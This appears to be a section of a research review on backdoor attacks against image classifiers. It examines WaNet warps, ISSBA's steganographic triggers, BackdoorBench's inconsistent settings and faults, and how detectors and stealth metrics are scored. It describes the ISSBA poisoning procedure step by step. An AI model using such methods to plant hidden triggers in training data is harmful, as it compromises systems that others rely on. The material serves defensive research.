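On CIFAR-10, the attacker's warp changes the label in more than 99% of cases, while adding jitter to the same warp brings accuracy back to within a percentage point of its normal level. The network is therefore distinguishing between sub-pixel movements. This comparison doesn't test unrelated smooth warps, for the reason given above. VinAI Research lists slightly different all-to-one figures for GTSRB, 98.87% clean accuracy and 99.33% attack success, but the other rows agree.

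On CelebA, the all-to-all attack succeeds 78.58% of the time, compared with 99.33% for the all-to-one attack. Most of this gap probably comes from the task. The network has to recognise the true class before it can move the label up by one, whereas an all-to-one backdoor can ignore everything in the picture except the trigger. The network classifies only 78.73% of clean faces correctly. The eight classes are combinations of heavy makeup, an open mouth and a smile, and are evidently hard to tell apart.

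Nguyen and Tran drew eight random warps and trained a separate CIFAR-10 network on each. Clean accuracy was 94.42 ± 0.08%, attack success was 99.40 ± 0.21%, and accuracy with the noise warp was 93.16 ± 0.43%. This shows that the CIFAR-10 result did not depend on a lucky draw, since almost any random warp works as a trigger. It does not show that each network responds only to its own warp.

The WaNet paper also tests the attack through a camera, using phone photographs of 50 clean and 50 triggered images displayed on a screen. The network classified 98% of the clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 96% of the triggered ones (48 out of 50). With so few images, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

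The camera test also provides evidence about the role of artefacts. Photographing a screen resamples and blurs the whole image, so a backdoor that depended on exact pixel values would probably have failed. If blur alone triggered the backdoor, the clean photographs should have triggered it too, but they rarely did. The test is less informative about physical attacks, because the researchers warped the images by computer before displaying them. Warping a real street scene by a fraction of a pixel would be much harder than putting a Post-it on a stop sign.

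The method also works on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with text, but the results vary more. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) used the same 70/10/20 split to attack CLIP through prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs for a new task. On the "seen" part of nine datasets, attack success ranged from 80.07% for textures to 98.68% for aircraft. On the "unseen" part, it was 90.02% for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but only 44.36% for EuroSAT's satellite images. Clean accuracy on EuroSAT also fell from 92.71% on the seen part to 43.49% on the unseen part, so the tuned model had trouble with those images even without a trigger.

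## How are invisible triggers made different for every image?

ISSBA (invisible sample-specific backdoor attack) computes new noise for each image, whereas Blended uses the same picture for every triggered image and WaNet uses the same warp. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* because they thought most defences depend on every triggered image containing the same trigger. Their attacker, like Blended's, can tamper only with the training data.

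The noise comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

### Hiding a message in a photograph

The simplest way to hide a message in an image is to overwrite the last binary digit of each colour value, which is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. To store a 1, the sender changes a value of 100 to 101 but leaves a value of 101 as it is. Nobody will notice a change of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The recipient reads the message by checking which values are odd. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, turned this into a backdoor trigger by hiding the same text in every poisoned image.

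Printing or compressing a picture scrambles the last digits of its pixel values, so a message hidden there is easily lost. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, needed a more robust method because they wanted to hide web links in printed photographs for a phone camera to read, like an invisible QR code. They trained two neural networks together to learn a code rather than designing one by hand.

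The first network, the encoder, takes a 400 by 400 pixel photograph and a string of 100 bits. It spreads the bits over a 50 by 50 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, so that information about the bits is available everywhere in the image. It outputs a residual, a small positive or negative change for every colour value. Adding the residual to the photograph gives the encoded image. The second network, the decoder, receives only the encoded image and outputs a probability for each bit.

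The encoder and decoder start without a code and learn one during training. At each step, the encoder hides a random string in a photograph. The software then tilts, blurs, recolours and compresses the result, and the decoder tries to recover the string. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the errors, so the result can be any code that survives the distortions. Tancik and colleagues tested the finished system on 18 combinations of camera and printer or screen, and the decoder got 98.7% of the bits right on average.

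Sending the message would be easy if the encoder could ruin the photograph, so three of the four training losses penalise visible changes. Li and colleagues adopted the StegaStamp design for ISSBA and minimised

L = 2.0·L_R + 1.5·L_P + 0.5·L_C + 1.5·L_M

| Loss | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, L_R | 2.0 | Large changes to the colour values |
| Perceptual, L_P | 1.5 | Differences between original and encoded image according to LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to approximate human judgement |
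| Critic, L_C | 0.5 | Encoded images that a third network can distinguish from ordinary ones |
| Message, L_M | 1.5 | Bits that the decoder gets wrong |

The message loss is a cross-entropy. If a bit is 1 and the decoder gives that a probability of 0.9, the loss for the bit is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 for a coin-flip guess of 0.5 and to 2.30 for a confident mistake of 0.1. Each of the four losses has its own scale, so their weights don't show their relative importance.

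In the original StegaStamp, Tancik and colleagues kept the weights on the three image losses at zero until the decoder was accurate, then raised them gradually, so the encoder learned to embed a readable message before it learned to hide it. Changes are generally harder to see in fur or leaves than in clear sky, so the image losses favour different residuals for different photographs.

### From string to poisoned example

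Li and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on clean images from the dataset they meant to poison, which took 7 hours and 35 minutes for their ImageNet images. Training with the decoder made the encoder embed a signal that a network can detect. After training, the attacker needs only the encoder.

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a cat, and the attacker's target is class 0. He chooses a string to stand for that class, which can be its name, its number or even a random character. He then poisons the photograph as follows:

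1. He gives the encoder the photograph and the string.
2. The encoder returns a residual for that particular photograph.
3. He adds the residual, which leaves a picture that still looks like the same cat.
4. He changes the label from "cat" to class 0 and puts the picture back in the training set.

The attacker encodes the same string into other photographs. Encoding takes about 0.2 seconds per image, so 10,000 images take just over half an hour. The victim then trains a classifier as usual. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker uses the encoder to embed the same string in a new photograph.

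Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if and only if

T(G(x_i)) ≠ T(G(x_j)) for all x_i ≠ x_j

where G turns a clean image x into a poisoned one, and T(G(x)) is the trigger in that poisoned image. This is a weak requirement, because two triggers that differ at a single pixel satisfy it. It also leaves open what T should extract from the image. Li and colleagues say that Blended fails the definition because its trigger is always the same pattern. But if "trigger" means the change in pixel values, Blended's change, α(k − x), also depends on the photograph. The same goes for hiding a fixed text in the last digits, since a value of 100 needs a change where a value of 101 doesn't.

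So an attack can satisfy the definition even if the classifier responds to the same feature in every triggered image.

### How well the attack works

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on two datasets. One was a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The other contained 38,000 photographs of 100 celebrities from MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition dataset, with a fifth held back for testing. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

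| Attack | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet attack success | MS-Celeb-1M clean accuracy | MS-Celeb-1M attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended (corner square) | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

ISSBA does about as well as the visible patch and better than "Blended". For "Blended", Li and colleagues blended a white square of 20 by 20 pixels into the corner at 10% opacity, rather than using the full-image attack of Chen and colleagues.

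The choice of network and target label made little difference to attack success. With VGG-16, an older network design, the success rate was 98.6% on ImageNet and 100% on faces. With three other target labels, it was at least 99.3%.

Attack success was still above 95% on both datasets when Li and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the training images. On ImageNet, 2% means 2,000 poisoned images in the target class, class 0, which has only 500 genuine ones. At 10%, the poisoned images outnumber the genuine ones in that class by about twenty to one.

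Other experiments have found ISSBA less effective at low poisoning rates. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, reports at most 50% attack success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and at most 90% at the highest rate tested. Zhu, Li and colleagues, one of whom also worked on ISSBA, had even less success with it in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023). Their attack success rate was less than 2% on an ImageNet subset with 0.8% poisoning, and about 9% on a face dataset with 4% poisoning.

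The face result is hard to reconcile with the success rate above 95% that Li and colleagues reported at half the poisoning rate. Zhu and colleagues used different faces and smaller images, 128 pixels wide instead of 224. They also poisoned fewer images, 320 at 4% compared with about 608 at 2% for Li and colleagues. Small images alone don't prevent the attack, because *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reached 99.03% on CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide. However, it used 10% poisoning for ISSBA and 1% for BadNets and Blended. ISSBA seems dependable at 10%, but the single figure for 2% is much less secure.

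### Borrowing another image's residual

Li and colleagues tested whether each residual works only on the image it was made for. For every test image x, they picked another test image x′ at random, computed the residual for x′ and added it to x. If the triggers are exclusive, the model should almost never predict the target label for these images.

| Residual | ImageNet | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
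| The image's own | 99.5% | 100% |
| Borrowed from another image | 23.3% | 98.1% |

ISSBA gives each face image a different residual, but almost any of these residuals will also activate the backdoor on other faces, so the triggers are not sample-specific in practice. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because faces have similar features, which helps the learned trigger generalise. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs, which puts the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place each time. Such similar images may produce similar residuals, but the test doesn't show whether the cause lies in the residuals or in the classifier.

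On ImageNet, most borrowed residuals fail, but their 23.3% success rate is still far above the 0.0% for an unpoisoned model. The high failure rate also doesn't show that the classifier learned a different trigger for each photograph. Suppose the message in the last-digit code requires an odd value at a certain pixel. A photograph with the value 100 needs a change of +1. Adding the same change to a photograph with the value 101 gives 102, which is even, so the bit is now wrong. For two unrelated photographs, about half the bits will be wrong, which destroys the message. A classifier that had learned one fixed pattern of odd and even values would therefore fail the borrowing test, even though its trigger was identical in every correctly encoded image.

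ISSBA's learned code is more complicated, but the same reasoning applies. The residual has to fit each photograph, but the feature it creates in the finished image could be the same every time.

Another experiment also suggests a shared feature. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 images of random noise through the encoder and gave them to the backdoored classifiers. Attack success was 100% for the ImageNet model and 99.9% for the face model. The rates were the same for 1,000 everyday photographs from a different dataset, Microsoft COCO. So the trigger can work even when the image contains no recognisable object.

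The noise result would be stronger if Li and colleagues had reported how the classifiers labelled the noise images before encoding. At 10% poisoning, class 0 has about twenty times as many training images as any other ImageNet class, so a classifier might choose it by default for an image unlike anything it has seen. This is less of a worry for the COCO photographs, which resemble ImageNet's.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), published shortly before ISSBA, trains triggers to work on only one image each. A generator, trained together with the classifier, draws a visible pattern for each image. The pattern hides no message, whereas the 2019 steganographic attack hides a fixed text by a fixed rule and ISSBA hides a fixed string by a learned rule. In training, about a tenth of the images carry their own pattern and the target label, and another tenth carry a different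 image's pattern and keep their correct label. A further loss, ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, penalises the generator g for giving different images similar patterns. Without it, the generator draws the same pattern for every image. On CIFAR-10, an image's own pattern produced the target label 99.32% of the time, while the classifier still labelled 88.16% of images with borrowed patterns correctly. Unlike ISSBA's attacker, the attacker here must control training.

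### Did the classifier learn the message or the encoder's fingerprint?

Li and colleagues say that the classifier learns a mapping from the hidden string to the target label. If so, it does something like the decoder's job and responds to one particular message. But the encoder may also leave a similar trace in every image, whatever the message is, and a classifier could learn to detect that trace and ignore the message.

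ISSBA's training data can't teach a classifier to distinguish the attack's specific string from any other string the encoder might embed. Every poisoned image contains the same string from the same encoder, and no correctly labeled image contains a different one. A classifier that assigned class 0 to every image the encoder had modified would therefore make no extra mistakes in training. WaNet's noise mode adds roughly the kind of counterexample that ISSBA lacks, since it trains on images with jittered warps that keep their correct labels.

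There is some evidence that encoders of this type leave fingerprints. Tancik and colleagues noticed that theirs added distracting patterns at the edges of the image, perhaps to help the decoder locate it, and they raised the residual penalty there to reduce them. A pattern that helps to locate the image would be useful whatever the message was. The message itself is also learnable, since the decoder reads it from photographs it has never seen. A classifier could therefore plausibly use the fingerprint, the message or both.

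The experiments on borrowed residuals and random noise don't show whether the backdoored model responds to the encoded message or to the encoder's fingerprint. Encoded noise contains both the message and any fingerprint, while a borrowed residual could damage either. Li and colleagues also attacked ImageNet with an encoder trained on faces, and did the reverse. The attack success rate stayed above 99%, so an attacker can reuse an encoder on a new dataset. But the same encoder still produces both the poisoned training images and the attack images, so any fingerprint it leaves is in both.

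Two simple experiments would be more informative:

- Poison with one string and attack with another, using the same encoder. If attack success stays high, the classifier is detecting the fingerprint. If it collapses, the classifier depends on the message.
- Poison with two strings, each tied to a different target label. A classifier that reliably sends each string to its own label must be reading at least part of the message.

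*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on backdoor detection, says that a classifier poisoned with ISSBA sends encoded images to the classes their strings indicate, which implies that the second experiment would succeed. But this statement describes the attack, and the ISSBA result that accompanies it covers only a single target label.

*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) addresses the question more directly. It reuses the StegaStamp design, with the same four loss weights, to attack networks that learn to represent images without labels. The paper says that the content of the string doesn't matter as long as every backdoored image contains the same one, and its attack reached 96.57% success in its best setting. So the string needn't have anything to do with the target class, but a classifier could still be reading an arbitrary string. StegaStamp still influences newer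 attacks, such as the one in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), so the answer would apply to more than ISSBA.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the variation between residuals makes the backdoor harder to learn. They took the residual from one ISSBA image and added it unchanged to every poisoned image and every triggered test image. They did this with three different residuals, and all three fixed versions had higher attack success than ordinary ISSBA at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. A network learns a fixed pattern more easily than whatever ordinary ISSBA images have in common.

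They also offer a proof that fixed triggers should make the network at least as confident in the target label, on average, as varying ones do. The proof treats the network as a kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model, and assumes that images are uniformly random. It lends some support to the experiment, but is of little use for predicting how large the gap should be in a real network.

Making the noise stronger may not compensate for the variation. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a harder setting, where they poisoned only images already in the target class, so every label stayed correct. Multiplying ISSBA's residuals by 8 raised attack success from 0.90% to only 1.48%. In the same setting, increasing the warp strength of WaNet without noise mode from 0.5 to 2 raised attack success from 1.44% to 60.02%.

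Qiu and colleagues measured how precisely a trigger must match the original to activate the backdoor. They searched for the largest change to the trigger that still produces the target label, and converted it into an "exclusivity" score. A score of 0% means that almost any distortion of the trigger works, and 100% means that only the exact trigger does.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
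|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34.01% |
| Blended | 0.99% | 3.92% | 29.27% |
| Input-aware | 6.18% | 14.84% | 38.19% |
| ISSBA | 21.98% | 23.34% | 43.00% |

ISSBA has the highest score on all three datasets. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons: its noise is very faint, which leaves little room for distortion, and it varies with the image. Both may well contribute, because the input-aware trigger also varies but is much more visible, and its scores fall between Blended's and ISSBA's. Even ISSBA's scores are far from 100%, so its backdoor tolerates a good deal of distortion. The score covers only changes to a trigger's pixels, so it doesn't show how the backdoor responds when the same encoder embeds a different string.

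Either a message or a fingerprint would give the classifier a single feature to detect in every triggered image, even though no two residuals are the same. For a detector that examines the classifier's internal representations, this shared property may matter more than which of the two is used.

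## Do benchmarks build these attacks in comparable ways?

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues train the BadNets, Blended and ISSBA models in nearly the same way, but they train the WaNet models differently. Other researchers test detectors on these models, and they can mistake an effect of how a model was trained for a property of its trigger.

### What BackdoorBench contains

Wu and colleagues built the benchmark because papers on new attacks and defences tended to compare them with only a few older ones, in settings that varied from paper to paper. The 2022 version covers eight attacks, each tested with no defence and against each of nine defences. They ran these 80 combinations at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and with five network architectures, giving 8,000 results. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes), the German traffic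 signs of GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels).

The 2024 version has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues evaluated 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences. They kept PreAct-ResNet18 and a form of VGG-19, and replaced the other three architectures with ConvNeXt-tiny and a vision transformer. They report 11,492 results, while testing every combination would have produced 15,360. Some of the missing results may be due to defences that need batch normalisation layers, which not every architecture has.

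The public code doesn't quite match that paper. The project's README lists 16 attacks and 28 defences. It leaves out Adaptive-Blend, BELT, TaCT and Marksman, but includes all four attacks compared here. In a journal version published in August 2025, Wu and colleagues increased the number of analysis tools from 18 to 23. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) still builds on version 1, so "tested on BackdoorBench" can refer to different versions of the benchmark.

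For each setting, researchers can download the backdoored model, its poisoned training images and its triggered test images, plus noise-mode images for WaNet. Two teams can therefore test their detectors on exactly the same network, which they could not do if each trained its own.

But each downloaded model reflects only one random seed, because Wu and colleagues fixed the seed at 0 throughout the 2022 evaluations. They repeated the poisoning-rate experiments with five seeds to check whether this mattered, and attack success varied little except under two defences, one of which was Neural Cleanse. This doesn't show that a detector would score the same on networks trained with different seeds.

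### The settings side by side

Wu and colleagues used the parameter values recommended in each attack's original paper. If the paper didn't recommend a value, they looked for one that gave results close to the published ones, then kept it for every other dataset and architecture.

Every attack targets class 0 ("airplane" on CIFAR-10), and models generally train for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128. Without poisoning, PreAct-ResNet18 reaches a clean accuracy of 93.90% on CIFAR-10 in this version.

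| Setting on CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | White 3×3 square, bottom right corner | Hello Kitty over the whole image, opacity 0.2 | Noise from an encoder trained for 140,000 steps | One fixed warp |
| What the attacker controls | Data | Data | Data | Data and training |
| Learning rate | Falls smoothly | Falls smoothly | Falls smoothly | Drops after passes 100, 200, 300 and 400 |
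| Triggered images at 5% poisoning | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | About 2,500 per pass |
| Extra correctly labelled images | None | None | None | About two per triggered image |
| Minimum attack success at 5% | No estimate | About 99% | About 93% | About 83% |

The last row contains estimates, which the section on backdoor strength derives below.

The extra images belong to WaNet's noise mode. Wu and colleagues set its "cross ratio" to 2, which matches the original recipe. They don't list the grid size k or the warp strength s, but by their own rule these should be Nguyen and Tran's values, 4 and 0.5. The grid size is worth checking before using a WaNet model, because Wu and colleagues later found that WaNet has a high success rate only when the grid is large enough.

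WaNet also differs, less obviously, in its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering the rate towards the end of training usually helps a network reach a better solution. The other three networks finish with tiny steps, but if WaNet also trains for 100 passes, its rate never falls because the first scheduled drop comes just as training ends.

### Attacks that share a name

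Attacks with the same name can have different settings, and researchers can choose among several implementations. *BackdoorBox* (2023), for example, is an open-source Python toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences.

"Blended" is the most misleading name. Chen and colleagues blended a picture over the whole photograph, and Wu and colleagues do the same in BackdoorBench. But in the ISSBA paper, Li and colleagues used the name for a 20 by 20 pixel corner square blended in at 10% opacity. This square covers 0.8% of the image, about the same share as the BadNets square in BackdoorBench (0.9%).

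The "Blended" attack that ISSBA beats in the ISSBA paper is a faint patch, so the result doesn't show how ISSBA compares with full-image blending. Putting figures from that paper and BackdoorBench in one "Blended" column mixes two attacks that differ in how much of the image the trigger covers.

Even full-image versions of the blended attack vary. Keenan and colleagues test their detector on BackdoorBench models with a Hello Kitty trigger, but in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, their "blended" trigger is random noise at an opacity of 0.2. The Hello Kitty image and the noise behaved quite differently in the original face-recognition experiments.

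The labels for WaNet are also confusing. Wu and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, and *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* both classify its trigger as sample-specific. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, though the resulting pixel changes vary. Wu and colleagues also classify WaNet as "static" in their overview of the attacks, but group it with ISSBA as "dynamic" when they compare architectures. Findings about "dynamic" or "sample-specific" triggers may therefore cover an attack whose transformation never changes.

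### Fitting ISSBA into a smaller image

Li and colleagues first tested ISSBA on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 colour values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. A 100-bit message like StegaStamp's would have about 1,500 values per bit in the larger image and 31 in the smaller one. For the smaller image, the encoder would probably need stronger noise, a shorter message or less protection against distortion to keep the message readable.

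Wu and colleagues set the "encoded bit" to 1 in BackdoorBench. This could mean that the message is a single bit, or that every bit in a longer message is 1. The message's length affects how much information the encoder has to hide, so the noise in BackdoorBench may be a different kind from that in the original paper, even though both attacks work.

Generating ISSBA images takes a long time, so Wu and colleagues leave this step out of their attack scripts and offer finished images for download. Everyone who uses these images depends on the same encoder. If that encoder leaves a distinctive trace, a detector could do well on every ISSBA model in the benchmark by recognizing the trace, then fail on images from another encoder.

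### How strong are the backdoors?

A detector can't catch a backdoor that the network hardly learned. To see how much this matters, it helps to look at the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), the score that both Wu and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues use for defences:

DER = (max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a defence that changes neither rate.

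The attack success rate (ASR) can't fall by more than its starting value, so even a perfect defence can't achieve a DER above (ASR + 1)/2. If the backdoor initially works only 30% of the time, the best possible DER is 0.65.

AUROC has the same ceiling if a detector perfectly recognises an active backdoor but gives triggered images that fail to activate it the same scores as clean images. With 80% attack success, the detector ranks 80% of the triggered images above every clean image and gets half the comparisons right for the rest, so its AUROC is 0.90. The detector has made no errors, since a failed trigger hasn't made the network do anything abnormal.

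The DER formula also gives a minimum for the attack success rate before defence, 2 × DER − 1. The highest CIFAR-10 DERs that Keenan and colleagues list at 5% poisoning are 0.995 for Blended, 0.965 for ISSBA and 0.913 for WaNet. The minimum values in the settings table come from these figures.

These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that WaNet is the weakest attack. But two unrelated defences and three versions of Keenan and colleagues' detector all score between 0.89 and 0.92 on WaNet, as one would expect if they were close to a ceiling. The scores on GTSRB are even closer together, with several methods between 0.962 and 0.964. WaNet's attack success is therefore probably not far above 83% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on GTSRB. Nguyen and Tran's own CIFAR-10 model reached 99.55%, though with twice the poisoning rate. Some of WaNet's apparent resistance to defences may be due to a weaker backdoor.

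The poisoning rate has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that attack success without a defence rose with the rate in most cases on CIFAR-10. The choice of images to poison also affected success at 1% but made little difference at 10%. Keenan and colleagues found that all the defences they compared improved as the rate rose. At 0.1%, their best method averaged a DER of only 0.70, which implies a mean attack success of at least 40% without a defence. If the true figure was close to 40%, the method scored near the maximum possible, and its low DER is not evidence of poor detection.

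The same percentage also gives a different ratio of triggered images to genuine class 0 images on each dataset. At 5%, CIFAR-10 has 2,500 triggered images and 5,000 genuine ones, CIFAR-100 has 2,500 and 500, and Tiny ImageNet has 5,000 and 500.

Architecture can matter more than the trigger. On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, Wu and colleagues couldn't reliably plant BadNets, ISSBA or WaNet in EfficientNet-B3, though all three worked in PreAct-ResNet18. EfficientNet-B3 also learned the clean task badly, reaching only 64.69% accuracy under the same basic training. In the 2024 version, ISSBA and WaNet also did worse in VGG-19 than in the other two networks compared, both of which have connections that skip some layers.

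Wu and colleagues found that the network often learned BadNets images more slowly than clean ones, although the backdoor ended up strong, whereas it learned Blended images quickly. They suspect that the BadNets square is too small to survive augmentation, the random changes that researchers make to training images. (In the 2022 version they described training without augmentation.) If augmentation shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction, a 3×3 square in the corner would vanish from about 40% of the images and stay whole in only 31%. The same shift would leave most of a full-image cartoon in view.

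Wu and colleagues report that, of the attacks in their 2022 benchmark, BadNets varies most across datasets and Blended varies least. BadNets did better on Tiny ImageNet, where they used a larger square patch. A patch attack's poor results in a benchmark may therefore be due to the patch's size and position.

### What would isolate the effect of spread?

A lower detection rate for WaNet than for BadNets does not show that spreading the trigger over the whole image makes it harder to detect, because the attacks differ in too many other ways. WaNet's trigger is also faint, and its training uses noise-mode images, a different learning-rate schedule and triggered images that change from one pass to the next. Its attack success probably differs as well.

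The training recipe alone can decide the result, as it did when noise mode let Nguyen and Tran's networks pass Neural Cleanse.

The same confusion affects explanations of what the backdoor does to the network. Wu and colleagues measured how steeply the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rises when the weights change. For WaNet, unlike most other attacks, it rose very steeply even on clean images. They suggest that a backdoor can affect how the network learns clean images, but the noise images or the learning rate could also explain the steep rise.

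BadNets and Blended are a better pair to compare, because Wu and colleagues train both with the same recipe and no extra images. The two triggers still differ in faintness, pattern and resistance to augmentation, as well as in how much of the image they cover.

A controlled experiment would take one fixed pattern of increases and decreases and vary only the area it covers, weakening it over larger areas to keep its Euclidean size constant. Starting from a change of 127.5 per colour value in a 3×3 square, the other sizes would be:

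| Area covered | Colour values changed | Change to each |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 27 | 127.5 |
| 8×8 | 192 | 47.8 |
| 16×16 | 768 | 23.9 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 12.0 |

Some of the larger changes would clip in real photographs, so the whole series might need to be weaker. The researchers would use the same architecture, schedule, augmentation and poisoned images each time, and train several networks per size with different seeds. If attack success still varied, they could score detectors only on triggered images that activate the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues already do this in their language-model experiments.

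In this series, the trigger still gets fainter as it gets larger. A second series that changes each pixel value by the same amount at every size would help to separate the effect of size from that of faintness, though the smallest squares might then be too weak for the model to learn.

Testing the effect of noise mode requires training networks with a patch trigger and networks with a warp trigger, each with and without noise images. For the patch, the noise images could contain a square with a different pattern and keep their correct labels. If noise mode made both triggers harder to detect by a similar amount, that would suggest that the training recipe explains why the warp is hard to detect. If the warp remained harder to detect than the patch in both conditions, at equal attack success, the trigger itself would be the better explanation.

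### Faults in the released data

Keenan and colleagues found three problems when they used BackdoorBench:

- On Tiny ImageNet, the public leaderboard gives identical clean accuracy and attack success at 0.1% and 1% poisoning for ISSBA, Blended and BadNets. They attribute this to a data-entry error.
- They couldn't recover the full triggered images for two attacks, Label Consistent and Input-Aware, because the download lacks files needed to process them.
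- They couldn't reproduce the published attack success rates for BadNets.

The first fault makes comparisons across poisoning rates on Tiny ImageNet unreliable, but it doesn't directly affect their main results, which use a 5% poisoning rate. They dropped Label Consistent, Input-Aware and BadNets altogether because of the other two faults.

This left seven attacks and 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They tested six of the attacks on all four datasets, but tested SIG, which adds faint stripes to the image, only on CIFAR-10. They don't explain why, but the reason may be that SIG poisons only images that already belong to the target class. A CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the training set and a Tiny ImageNet class 0.5%, so a 5% poisoning rate is impossible on either dataset. An average GTSRB class, at about 2.3%, is also too small.

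Losing BadNets matters more for comparing triggers by how much of the image they cover. Wu and colleagues classify six of the seven remaining attacks as covering the whole image. The seventh, TrojanNN, uses a local pattern that the attacker optimises to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. This pattern may well leave a more conspicuous trace than a plain white square, so Keenan and colleagues' results can't show how full-image triggers compare with an ordinary patch.

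## Can triggered images be recognised without the model?

A mechanistic anomaly detector is supposed to flag an image because of how the network processes it. But the network's activations also carry much information about the image itself, including any blur, noise or faint cartoon. If a simple filter can pick out triggered images from the pixels alone, a detector that uses activations may be responding to the same image features, and its high score would not show that it had detected abnormal processing.

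### What people noticed

Nguyen and Tran took 25 German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people who had been trained on how each attack works then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack.

| Trigger | Triggered images missed | Clean images wrongly flagged | Errors over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
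| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet was by far the hardest to spot, but people still caught 61.4% of the warped signs. Nguyen and Tran compare the 38.6% miss rate with the 50% expected from random guessing. This comparison understates how well people did, because they labelled only 39.4% of all the images as triggered. Someone guessing at that rate would have missed 60.6% of the warped signs.

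People missed the Blended trigger less often than they missed the patch, even though Blended covers the whole image, so spreading a trigger out doesn't by itself hide it from people.

Traffic signs probably make a warp easier to see. In the two warped examples that people caught most often, a round sign was not quite round and a straight edge was slightly curved. Error rates could well be higher on CIFAR-10 photographs, which include subjects such as frogs that have no edges that should be straight. The participants' set also contained the original of every warped sign, which a real defender would not have.

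### Why pixel error is a poor guide to visibility

Attack papers often measure stealth by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the average pixel error on a logarithmic scale. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives the formula:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and the triggered image. A higher score, measured in decibels, means a smaller change, and an increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is one tenth as large.

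The blend in the earlier comparison changed every colour value by 12, so its MSE is 144 and its PSNR is 26.5. The white 3×3 patch of nearly the same Euclidean size has a PSNR of 26.6. PSNR can't distinguish a faint haze over the whole picture from a bright square in the corner, because it doesn't depend on where the changes are.

Li and colleagues report these figures for their ImageNet images:

| Trigger | PSNR | Largest change to a pixel value |
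|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.6 | 235.6 |
| ISSBA | 27.2 | 83.2 |
| Corner square at 10% opacity | 45.8 | 23.4 |

The faint square easily scores best because it is the BadNets square at a tenth of the strength, so its squared error is about a hundredth as large, which adds 20 decibels. Yet Li and colleagues say that the faint square is still "quite obvious", especially on a dark background, while ISSBA's images look natural even though their squared error is about 70 times as large. They didn't test this on people, but a pale square on black probably stands out more than noise that follows the texture of a photograph.

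Other measures of image change disagree with one another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares triggered images with their originals using ten measures, five of which are shown below for CIFAR-10. LPIPS, which is also used in ISSBA's training loss, measures visual difference with a neural network.

| Measure | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
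| Sum of absolute changes | 13.2 | 230 | 46.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.84 | 4.92 | 1.42 |
| Largest single change | 0.811 | 0.191 | 0.173 |
| PSNR | 25.8 | 21.0 | 31.5 |
| LPIPS | 0.0044 | 0.0483 | 0.0043 |

BadNets makes the smallest change by the first measure and the largest by the third. LPIPS, which is meant to approximate human judgement, gives BadNets and WaNet nearly equal scores, as does PSNR on Tiny ImageNet (26.5 and 26.6). In the traffic-sign study, however, people missed the warp more than four times as often as the patch. The two experiments used different images, but such a large gap is hard to reconcile with nearly equal scores.

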